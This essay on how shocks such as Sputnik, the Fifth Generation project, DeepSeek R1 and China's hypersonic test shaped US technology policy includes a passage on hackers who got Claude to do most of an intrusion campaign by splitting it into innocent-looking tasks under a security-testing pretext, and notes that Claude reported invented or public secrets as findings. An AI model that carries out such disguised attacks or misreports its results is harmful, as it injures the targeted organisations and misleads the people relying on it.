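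Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, lost his job in March 1999 after press reports that China had stolen the design of an American warhead. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, none of them espionage, and he spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Lee had seriously broken security rules by copying weapons codes onto portable tapes, but the government never showed that he gave them to anyone.

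### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018. Officials had worried for years about Chinese hacking and theft from American companies, and no single shock prompted the initiative. Attorney General Jeff Sessions wanted prosecutors to prioritize trade secret cases, and he told them to watch for "non-traditional collectors," a term that included researchers in universities and laboratories.

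The department never published a complete list of cases or defined what counted as one, so the available counts come from outsiders. *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases with about 150 defendants by December 2021. Nearly 90 percent of those charged were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, according to Yeh's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative*. Jeremy Wu, an advocate for Asian American scientists, also counted 77 cases, with 162 people affected. He said in Juan Zhang's *Fears of a China Initiative Revival Stir Anxiety Among Chinese American Academics* that prosecutors had charged more than two dozen scientists, none of them with espionage or trade secret theft. The low conviction rate partly reflects pending cases and defendants in China whom American courts could not reach.

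As the China Initiative went on, more of its cases concerned research integrity, which mostly meant failing to tell a university or grant agency about Chinese jobs or funding. *MIT Technology Review* found no research integrity cases from 2018, but in 2020 they made up 16 of 31 new cases. Agencies have good reasons to ask about other funding, such as to avoid paying twice for the same work. But the forms were often unclear, and an omission could lead to a federal fraud charge without any evidence that the researcher had passed on a secret.

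Two of the best-known cases fell apart:

- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding a Chinese university post while working on NASA grants. His first trial ended in a hung jury in June 2021. That September a judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for.
- **Gang Chen**, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was at home with his wife and daughter when agents arrested him on January 14, 2021, as Tong (2025), in *‘It Won’t Take Long Until It’s My Turn’*, recounts. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the connections at issue.

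Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas, was convicted on four counts. A judge threw out three of them in September 2022 (Robitzski, *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*), and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. The government won its case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent. He had lied when investigators asked him directly about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. In 2025 he took a post at a university in Shenzhen.

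The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matt Olsen, who ran the department's National Security Division, had reviewed the program for three months after the department lost prominent cases, according to Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech-enabled threats* (2022). He said he had found no decision based on bias. But he had heard concerns from civil rights advocates that the program "fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias," and he concluded that the prosecutions were discouraging scientists. He kept Chinese espionage a priority but set a higher standard for charging academics. Cases without a clear security element could lead to civil or administrative penalties instead of prosecution, according to Ambrose's *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (2022).

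### What fear did to research

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving did not necessarily plan to.

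The same researchers used the addresses on scientific papers to track actual moves. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75 percent after the program began and reached 2,621 in 2021. Zhang Mengran (2026) repeats these figures in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* as proof that Washington is harming itself. But the rise overlapped with the pandemic and with a period when Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the program.

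Studies with a comparison group find smaller effects. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, followed more than 113,000 life scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive relative to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, especially when papers were weighted by citations. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared scientists with and without Chinese names and estimated that output fell 2 to 6 percent among ethnically Chinese scientists in America. They also found that ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral program between 2016 and 2019.

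Neither study separates the effects of the China Initiative from those of tariffs, visa rules and general hostility. Together they make it likely that suspicion did some harm to American science, though much less than the survey answers alone might suggest. The loss of students could matter more over time, as it did when the Pentagon withdrew from universities in the 1970s.

### Spies who were real

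Fuchs did serious damage. In his confession, partly reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said the worst thing he had done was to give away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design. The University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)* credits him with saving the Soviets at least a year. Officials who had worked with him for years had good reason to wonder whom else they had misjudged.

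Chinese espionage is also well documented. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and he received 20 years in prison. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While secretly working with Chinese technology companies, he had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models.

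Specific evidence exposed these men. American codebreakers found Fuchs in intercepted Soviet messages, according to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2020), and Google had records of Ding's uploads. Searching a whole group for spies works much worse, because spies are rare. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 researchers that includes 20 spies, a screening method that catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 18 spies and about 1,000 innocent people. No form about foreign affiliations is nearly that accurate.

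This argues for better evidence while still taking the threat seriously. Some recent allegations concern conduct that a grant form would never reveal. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that prosecutors said posed as consulting firms to recruit people with security expertise for China (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*). In November a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen accused of gathering intelligence under cover of working for a think tank (CBS News, *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S.*). Prosecutors have not proved either set of allegations in court.

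### "China Initiative 2.0"

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that included instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Congress dropped the instructions in January 2026 after 82 groups backed a letter opposing them, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

Enforcement has increased even though the Justice Department no longer uses the name "China Initiative". WilmerHale's *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics* (2025) describes how the department now uses the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, in cases over researchers' ties to China. The government does not have to prove a civil case beyond reasonable doubt and can recover three times its losses. Universities have the money to pay, so they have a strong incentive to police their own staff.

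Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0." He added that most investigations had not yet led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Defense lawyers hear from people in trouble, so their impressions cannot show how common the investigations are. Uncharged cases would also be missing from any count of prosecutions, which makes the new effort harder to assess than the old one.

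AI researchers are exposed to all of this, and some proposals single them out. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit Americans from doing AI research with Chinese universities and companies. Congress has not passed it. Accusations that Chinese firms copied American models have since added to the pressure. The United States has a lot to lose if it handles this badly, because people who took their first degree in China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those who took it in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo.

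### Does suspicion silence critics?

Strauss hoped the Fuchs case would discourage physicists from speaking out, and in February 1950 he told the FBI's director that it would make many of them "very careful of what they say publicly." Galison and Bernstein found little sign that it did so at first. On February 3, twelve prominent physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. The physicist Hans Bethe attacked the project on television and in print. Secrecy did more to limit the debate. The AEC had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because it thought Bethe's article revealed too much. Bethe and others later decided to work on the bomb after all because of the Korean War, which began in June.

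The Oppenheimer case was a more direct threat to dissent because the advice he had given the government was used as evidence against him. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid." At Los Alamos, 492 people, more than half of the scientific staff, signed a protest. Scientists were evidently still willing to object, and within a few years Bethe and Rabi were advising Eisenhower, including on how to end nuclear testing. But Oppenheimer never advised the government again, and we can't know how much advice others withheld out of caution.

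Hu, Chen and Tao, by contrast, were not known as critics of any weapons program or technology race, and their prosecution under the China Initiative mainly harmed research. Scientists who are afraid to apply for federal grants seem likely to hesitate to testify against federal programs too, particularly if they have colleagues in China. But Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists about fear of doing research, not fear of speaking out on policy.

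## Foreign shocks in AI, from Japan's Fifth Generation project to DeepSeek

Foreign competition has alarmed AI researchers and the governments that pay them since the early 1980s. The first rival was Japan, an American ally.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. The "fifth generation" would reason from stored knowledge, whereas earlier machines mostly did arithmetic and followed fixed instructions. The planners hoped people could talk to the new machines in ordinary language. The project employed around 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

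Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, praised the project in an invited speech at the Tokyo conference and called for international collaboration. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, recounts that Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. AI researchers had lost much of their military funding in the 1970s after promising more than they could deliver, and Feigenbaum wanted to revive the field. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and that the United States needed its own large project. Garvey treats the warning as a way to raise money, but Feigenbaum may also have believed it, since Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in consumer electronics and were gaining fast in memory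 chips.

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency founded as ARPA after Sputnik, was planning a large computing program. Its director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were well behind and working on the wrong things. Cooper later admitted that he had still played up the Japanese threat to members of Congress. This worked so well that a House Armed Services Committee aide urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. It is a clearer case of threat inflation than the missile gap, because most of the analysts who estimated Soviet missile numbers believed their estimates.

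DARPA's 1983 plan for the program, *Strategic Computing*, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology." The agency intended to build a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles. Congress approved the money in December 1983. Only 13 percent of the first year's funding went to AI itself, while more than half went to microelectronics and supporting infrastructure, where projects were ready to start. Two eminent computer engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel doubted that AI was ready for the planned uses, but the panel did not report until December 1984, when the program was well under way.

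William Norris, the founder of Control Data, used the Japanese plan to persuade rival computer and chip makers to pool their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). According to Texas Monthly, the University of Texas and private contractors offered to rent it a $22 million building in Austin for $1 a year. Joint research by competitors risked antitrust lawsuits, so in 1984 Congress passed a law limiting the damages such ventures could face, and the relaxed rules remained after the fear of Japan's computers had faded. The National Academies report *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) lists MCC among the first ventures formed under the law.

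| Program | Spending | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982 to 1992 | About $417 million | Computers that reason and understand language | Working parallel computers and trained engineers, but little that industry wanted |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the military | Progress in parallel computing, but no machine intelligence |
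| MCC, from 1983 | $40 million to $70 million a year, at first all private | Shared research to compete with Japan | Better chip packaging and some spin-off companies, but little that members used |

The feared Japanese lead never appeared. By 1989 the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was telling the *Los Angeles Times* that its main goal was parallel processing, rather than language comprehension. In parallel processing, many processors work on a problem at once. The engineers did build impressive machines, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. But they had designed special hardware for logical reasoning while the industry moved toward small, cheap, general-purpose computers. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a 1992 *New York Times* article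 reporting that the government was willing to give the software away, even to foreigners.

MCC made a similar mistake. For three years it wrote 70 percent of its chip-design programs in LISP, a language popular with AI researchers but not adopted by any of its member companies. A Honeywell executive told Texas Monthly that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and gotten nothing for it.

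Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project, which it supposedly answered, and Garvey also cites a $500 million British program and a $1.5 billion European one. Some of the spending was worthwhile, since parallel computing proved very useful. But the Americans had treated Japan's ambitious plan as a likely outcome, a mistake similar to the one behind the missile gap.

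### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of that match, according to Axios (2017).

On July 20, two months after Ke's defeat, China's cabinet published a national AI plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The government aimed to catch up with the United States by 2020 and to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Axios, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Go had given China "a Sputnik moment." The direct evidence is fairly thin. According to Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government told the *Times*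 that the Go defeats had played a role.

The match against Ke cannot have started China's AI planning, which was already under way. China's cabinet had listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten any professional player. Government agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and in March 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, said that a national plan was already being drafted. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, Jeffrey Ding called it a myth that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 document, since companies and local governments had been making their own plans.

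The match against Lee could still have helped the plan's advocates win money and attention from senior leaders, since it took place more than a year before the plan appeared. AlphaGo probably made China's plan more ambitious and prominent, but China would very likely have had some national AI plan without it.

The plan alarmed Americans. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* observes that people began calling it a new Sputnik moment for Washington. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in 2021 warned that China could overtake the United States.

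### DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund manager, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests, R1 did about as well as o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and anyone could download it for free. Jamestown Foundation (2025) calls it the first Chinese model widely seen as a credible breakthrough at the frontier.

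The price caused more alarm than the performance. Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had trained the model for less than $6 million. The number came from the company's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it had built R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

This was the estimated cost of renting chips for V3's official training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the company's chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion, although the company used them for much more than one model. Both estimates could be roughly right because they measure different things, but it was a mistake to compare the cost of one training run with the entire budget of an American laboratory.

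Investors seem to have made that comparison. On January 27 shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. The share price had fully recovered by the summer.

The day before the fall, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment." President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry but also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Others disputed the ideas behind the comparison. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that V3 was about as cheap as one would expect, because training costs had been falling for years, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people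 who saw China overtaking the United States were misreading the event, and that open models were overtaking closed ones.

Andreessen, Amodei and LeCun each had an interest in his interpretation. Andreessen invested in AI companies and opposed heavy regulation, Amodei wanted stricter limits on chip exports to China, and LeCun's employer, Meta, gave its models away. This fits Birkland's later view of big events as symbols. But Amodei and LeCun were right that R1 differed from Sputnik in an important way. The Soviet Union had done something no country had done before and kept its rocket secret, while DeepSeek had nearly caught up with an existing American product and then published its methods.

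Some policies that people sometimes credit to R1 had been started or promised before its release. Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest $500 billion in American data centers, on January 21, the day after R1's release and six days before the market fell. Construction at its first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024. Trump had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on January 20, as he had promised during the campaign.

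R1 more plausibly affected several smaller measures. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices within days of the market fall, and other states and federal agencies followed. Senator Josh Hawley introduced his bill against AI research with China on January 29. In April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Officials had discussed such a restriction before R1, so the model at most hastened it. Trump reversed it that summer. R1 probably also helped persuade American companies and officials to support open models. Soon after R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August OpenAI released models that anyone could download.

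This is a modest list for an event that so many people compared to Sputnik. American companies were already building data centers as fast as they could, so R1 could do little to speed them up, though it did give them a new argument for continuing.

### Hackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers had split their work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defenses. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

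China denied involvement. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they needed to check its account or recognize the same hackers elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were in fact public, so the attack was less polished than readers might infer from the percentages.

The report did not point to an obvious remedy, because the alleged attackers were Chinese but the tool was American. It could prompt calls for better defenses from people worried mainly about China, or for rules on American companies from those worried mainly about AI. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulation a priority. LeCun replied that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that would hurt open models.

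The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify at a December hearing, but another Anthropic official appeared. No major federal law followed in those weeks. On December 11 Trump signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI, arguing that American companies had to be free to compete with foreign rivals. The hacking report probably did not cause the order, because Republicans had been trying to block state AI laws since the spring. But the foreign attack, carried out with an American model, also did not persuade the administration that those laws might be useful.

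### Two warnings in one week

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The method was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies evaded regional restrictions through intermediaries and shared subscriptions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called the copying the core of the companies' strategy and a threat to American technological leadership. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the copied data.

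Some of the agencies' claims about DeepSeek conflict with the release dates of the models involved. The agencies named twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used several of these for the updated versions of R1 and V3 that it released during 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until the end of September, after the period the agencies gave. The error does not disprove the general charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also made, but it makes the list poor evidence of how much the original R1 depended on copying.

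ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed her country's progress to self-reliance and called for cooperation. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese copied American models, they could "never get ahead of us."

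The same day, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a switch that lets people shut down an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Others wanted a select committee or a special session of Congress.

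The two alarms led to different demands. To stop the copying, the security agencies asked American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, and share information with one another. In November the Commerce Department also required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). These measures limit the technology available to Chinese companies, whereas the proposals that followed Coxon's warning would restrict what American companies can build.

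The September accusation alone does not explain the chip rule. The rule limits the computing power available to Chinese companies but does not stop them from collecting Claude's answers. The House had also passed a bill to control remote access to chips in September 2024, two years before the accusation. The agencies' accusation may have made the rule easier to defend, but the idea already existed, as Kingdon's account predicts.

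The foreign alarm also had advantages unrelated to China. The security agencies accused particular companies of past acts, whereas Coxon was predicting a disaster. The Commerce Department could restrict chips under existing law, but a mandatory shutdown switch or a pause required a new law, which Congress was poorly placed to pass. The House had only four more days in session before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to vote on a narrow bill about data centers and showed no sign of wanting broader regulation.

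Party also explains only part of the difference. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for the special session. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the shutdown bill with Lieu, but he responded to Coxon's warning by saying that AI needed to flourish and that Congress should be prudent. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong. Many other Democrats said they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority, and they won one in November.

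## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten episodes. A historian could dispute many of the entries, especially those on whether proposals were ready and how scrutiny changed. The China Initiative has no row because no sudden event set it off. The 2021 row covers a Chinese missile test that America's top general compared to Sputnik but that had much less effect.

| Case | Kind of shock | Harm at home | Evidence at the time | Attribution correct? | Proposals ready? | Main response | Change in scrutiny | Duration |
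|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb and Fuchs, 1949–50 | Feat, then espionage | None immediate | Strong | Yes | Yes | Hydrogen bomb, loyalty checks | Less public debate, more vetting | Weapons remain |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Feat | None | Strong | Yes | Partly | NASA, education act, later Apollo | More oversight, looser spending | NASA remains, Apollo's budget did not |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Feared feat | None | Weak | Right rival, wrong numbers | Yes | More missiles | Fell on officials who lowered estimates | Decades |
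| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Planned feat by an ally | None | Weak | Right country, imagined lead | Yes | Military AI program, industry consortium | Looser antitrust rules | About ten years; antitrust law remains |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Accident | Fallout in Europe | Strong | Yes | Yes, from opponents of nuclear power | Fewer reactors in some countries, safety agreements | Rose | Agreements remain |
| September 11, 2001 | Attack | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Strong | Yes | Yes | Surveillance powers, war | Fell, then rose after leaks | Some powers lapsed, most remain |
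| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Attack | 5 deaths | Weak at first | Early suspicion of Iraq was wrong | Partly | Biodefense spending, pathogen rules | Rose for scientists, not for the expansion | Laboratories and rules remain |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Supposed threat | None from Iraq | Weak | No | Yes | Invasion | Weak before the war, strong after | Authorization lasted until 2025 |
| Hypersonic test, 2021 | Feat | None | Fair | Right country, purpose disputed | Yes | Modest funding increases | New report to Congress, less budget detail | Increase mostly gone by 2026 request |
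| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Feat | Stock market losses | Strong on performance, weak on cost | Yes | Yes | App bans, a chip restriction | More for Chinese apps | Chip restriction reversed within months |

Americans usually identified the right country or group behind each shock, with Iraq as the main exception. They were much worse at judging how far ahead a rival was. They overestimated Soviet missile numbers and Japanese computers, and many investors misread how little DeepSeek had spent. Knowing who is behind a shock therefore does little to prevent overreaction.

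### China's hypersonic test

On July 27, 2021, China launched a rocket carrying what American officials described as a hypersonic glide vehicle. Such a weapon separates from its rocket and steers as it glides toward a target at more than five times the speed of sound. Intelligence sources told the *Financial Times* that October that the vehicle had circled the globe and struck within two dozen miles of its target (Bugos 2021, *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*). China said it had tested a reusable space vehicle. Acton (2021), in *China's Tests Are No Sputnik Moment*, suspected a weapon but could not rule out a space plane, because tests of the two can look identical.

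A glider released from orbit could approach over the South Pole, where the United States has less radar coverage. On October 27 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not know "if it's quite a Sputnik moment" but thought it was very close (Axios, *Top general*, 2021). A week later he conceded that Sputnik had been new, but the United States had been working on hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*, 2021). The vice chairman, General John Hyten, told CBS News that Sputnik had created a sense of urgency and the Chinese test had not, although it probably should. He also said China had carried out hundreds of hypersonic tests in five years and the United States only nine (CBS News, *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons*).

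The government did respond. In December Congress authorized most of the $3.8 billion the Pentagon had requested for hypersonic weapons and increased funding for several programs (Bugos 2022, *Congress Authorizes Accelerated Hypersonics Plan*). But the Pentagon had requested the money in May, before the test. Congress added $124 million to the Navy's main program and cut the budget for buying an Air Force missile that failed three booster tests that year. A spending bill the following March included an extra $550 million to launch 28 missile-warning satellites about a year early (C4ISRNET 2022, *Space Development Agency to launch next missile warning satellites earlier than expected*). *Pentagon to Speed Development of Hypersonic Weapons* (Bugos 2022) describes contracts with three companies for a prototype interceptor and a meeting between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and industry executives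 about speeding up development.

This response was unlike the one that followed Sputnik. Congress created no new agency, no president set a deadline, and stopgap budgets slowed work on the interceptor. The Pentagon's annual request for hypersonic research rose to $4.7 billion for fiscal 2023, according to *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024). It reached $6.9 billion for 2025, then fell to $3.9 billion for 2026, about where it had started. By comparison, NASA's budget grew about eightfold between 1961 and 1966. Four years after the test, the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) reported that the Pentagon still had no "programs of record" for these weapons, suggesting that it had not approved long-term funding plans.

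The Army planned to field its first hypersonic battery in 2023. The missile's booster failed a test five days after the *Financial Times* story, and a test of the full missile failed in June 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026). The battery entered service in 2026, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

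Several things probably kept the response small. China had been able to hit the United States with nuclear missiles since the 1980s, as Acton pointed out, so the test exposed little new danger. The technology was not new either. Verschuren (2021) notes in *China’s Hypersonic Weapons Tests Don’t Have to Be a Sputnik Moment* that the United States worked on a hypersonic glider in the 1960s and the Soviet Union on an orbital delivery system. Americans had been able to hear Sputnik's radio signal, but they learned of the Chinese test from a leak nearly twelve weeks later. Besides money, the obstacles included a shortage of wind tunnels, according to executives, and officials had not settled what the missiles were for.

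Acton and Verschuren both favored a more cautious response. They thought China was building such weapons to get past American missile defenses, and they wanted Washington to negotiate limits on those defenses. The Pentagon has instead embraced Golden Dome, a planned missile shield meant partly to stop hypersonic weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $37.9 billion for hypersonic weapons and defenses against them, a wider category than the earlier totals covered. In *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Congressional Research Service could not fully trace $13.5 billion of this to budget lines. A larger response may be under way, but after five years the 2021 test is only one of many possible reasons for it.

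### Four explanations for acceleration

Perceived hostile intent is the most obvious explanation for acceleration. It fits the hydrogen bomb, the missile gap and the surveillance powers that followed September 11. It also fits Chernobyl, since nobody thought Moscow had meant to contaminate Sweden. Japan's Fifth Generation project is the strongest evidence against it, because Japan was an ally, yet fear of its computers helped DARPA win money for a large program. Counting commercial rivalry as hostility would stretch the explanation to cover nearly any competitor. Perceived hostile intent was also not enough to cause acceleration in 2021, when Hyten thought China's new weapons looked designed for a first strike.

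A winnable contest explains the responses to Sputnik and the Fifth Generation project better than some of the other cases. A country can try to launch a bigger rocket or build a smarter computer than its rival, but there was nothing to win after Chernobyl. The contest over hypersonic weapons had no clear finish line. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts thought the United States was behind because Russia and China had already deployed such weapons, while others thought it was ahead because it was developing more kinds. The anthrax letters are the hardest case for this explanation, because biodefense grew enormously without a race to win. Leaders also choose their contests. Kennedy asked for a program in which the United States could beat the Soviets, and his advisers proposed a Moon landing. A winnable contest may be part of the response as well as a cause of it.

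Proposals that predated the crisis explain much of the Patriot Act, the Iraq War and DARPA's program. They also explain caution in the countries where opponents of nuclear power had a remedy ready before Chernobyl. This explanation is more useful than the others because it accounts for both acceleration and caution.

The 2021 test is the main evidence against this explanation, because the armed services had hypersonic programs ready to expand and got only modest increases. Kingdon's defenders could reply that policy windows help stalled proposals, and these were already moving. In the defense act for fiscal 2019, Congress had told the Pentagon to speed them up. That reply is reasonable, but it means we need to know what was holding a proposal back, because a frightened Congress can overcome political opposition in a week but can't fix a technical problem such as a faulty booster.

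Americans could treat Sputnik as a challenge partly because it exposed no similar danger at home, while Chernobyl raised awkward questions about the N Reactor at Hanford. The anthrax letters are the strongest evidence against this explanation. Officials suspected a domestic source within months and the biodefense program still kept growing, though the government did not publicly blame one of its own scientists until much later. France is also hard to explain this way because it kept finishing reactors after Chernobyl.

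The direction of a response probably depends most on which proposals were already waiting when the shock came, and governments choose speed more easily when the contest is winnable. Hostile intent seems to matter more for whether the government also seeks powers over people. Danger at home appears to lead to caution mainly when someone influential is willing to campaign on it.

### When acceleration brings new rules

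A government can speed up a technology and tighten the rules around it at the same time. After the anthrax letters, Congress greatly increased biodefense spending and made laboratories register dangerous pathogens. The 1958 education act paid for school laboratories and required a loyalty affidavit from student borrowers. Four years after Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, the government held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer, who had opposed that work, could keep his security clearance.

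In all three cases, many of the new rules applied to individuals, such as the laboratory workers who needed background checks. Stronger checks on the programs themselves often came after something had gone wrong, as with the Apollo fire and the Snowden leak. NASA was a partial exception, because Congress set up space committees at the start. The international agreements that followed Chernobyl instead put duties on governments and reactor operators. The number of new rules is therefore a poor measure of caution, because caution depends more on whom the rules bind.

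### Eisenhower, Kennedy and Bush

Leaders had some choice about how alarmed to sound. Eisenhower played down Sputnik and the missile gap, and the Arms Control Association says he and two of his defense secretaries understood the nuclear balance more subtly than many of their critics did. Kennedy campaigned on the gap. In a remark quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he called the conflicting claims about dates and numbers largely differences of degree. But whether a gap was expected at all depended on which numbers were used, since only the lowest official forecast of Soviet ICBMs was below the planned American force.

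Eisenhower's and Kennedy's positions explain part of the contrast. A missile gap would have been Eisenhower's fault, so he had as much reason to deny it as Kennedy had to announce it. Eisenhower also had better evidence, some of which he could not reveal.

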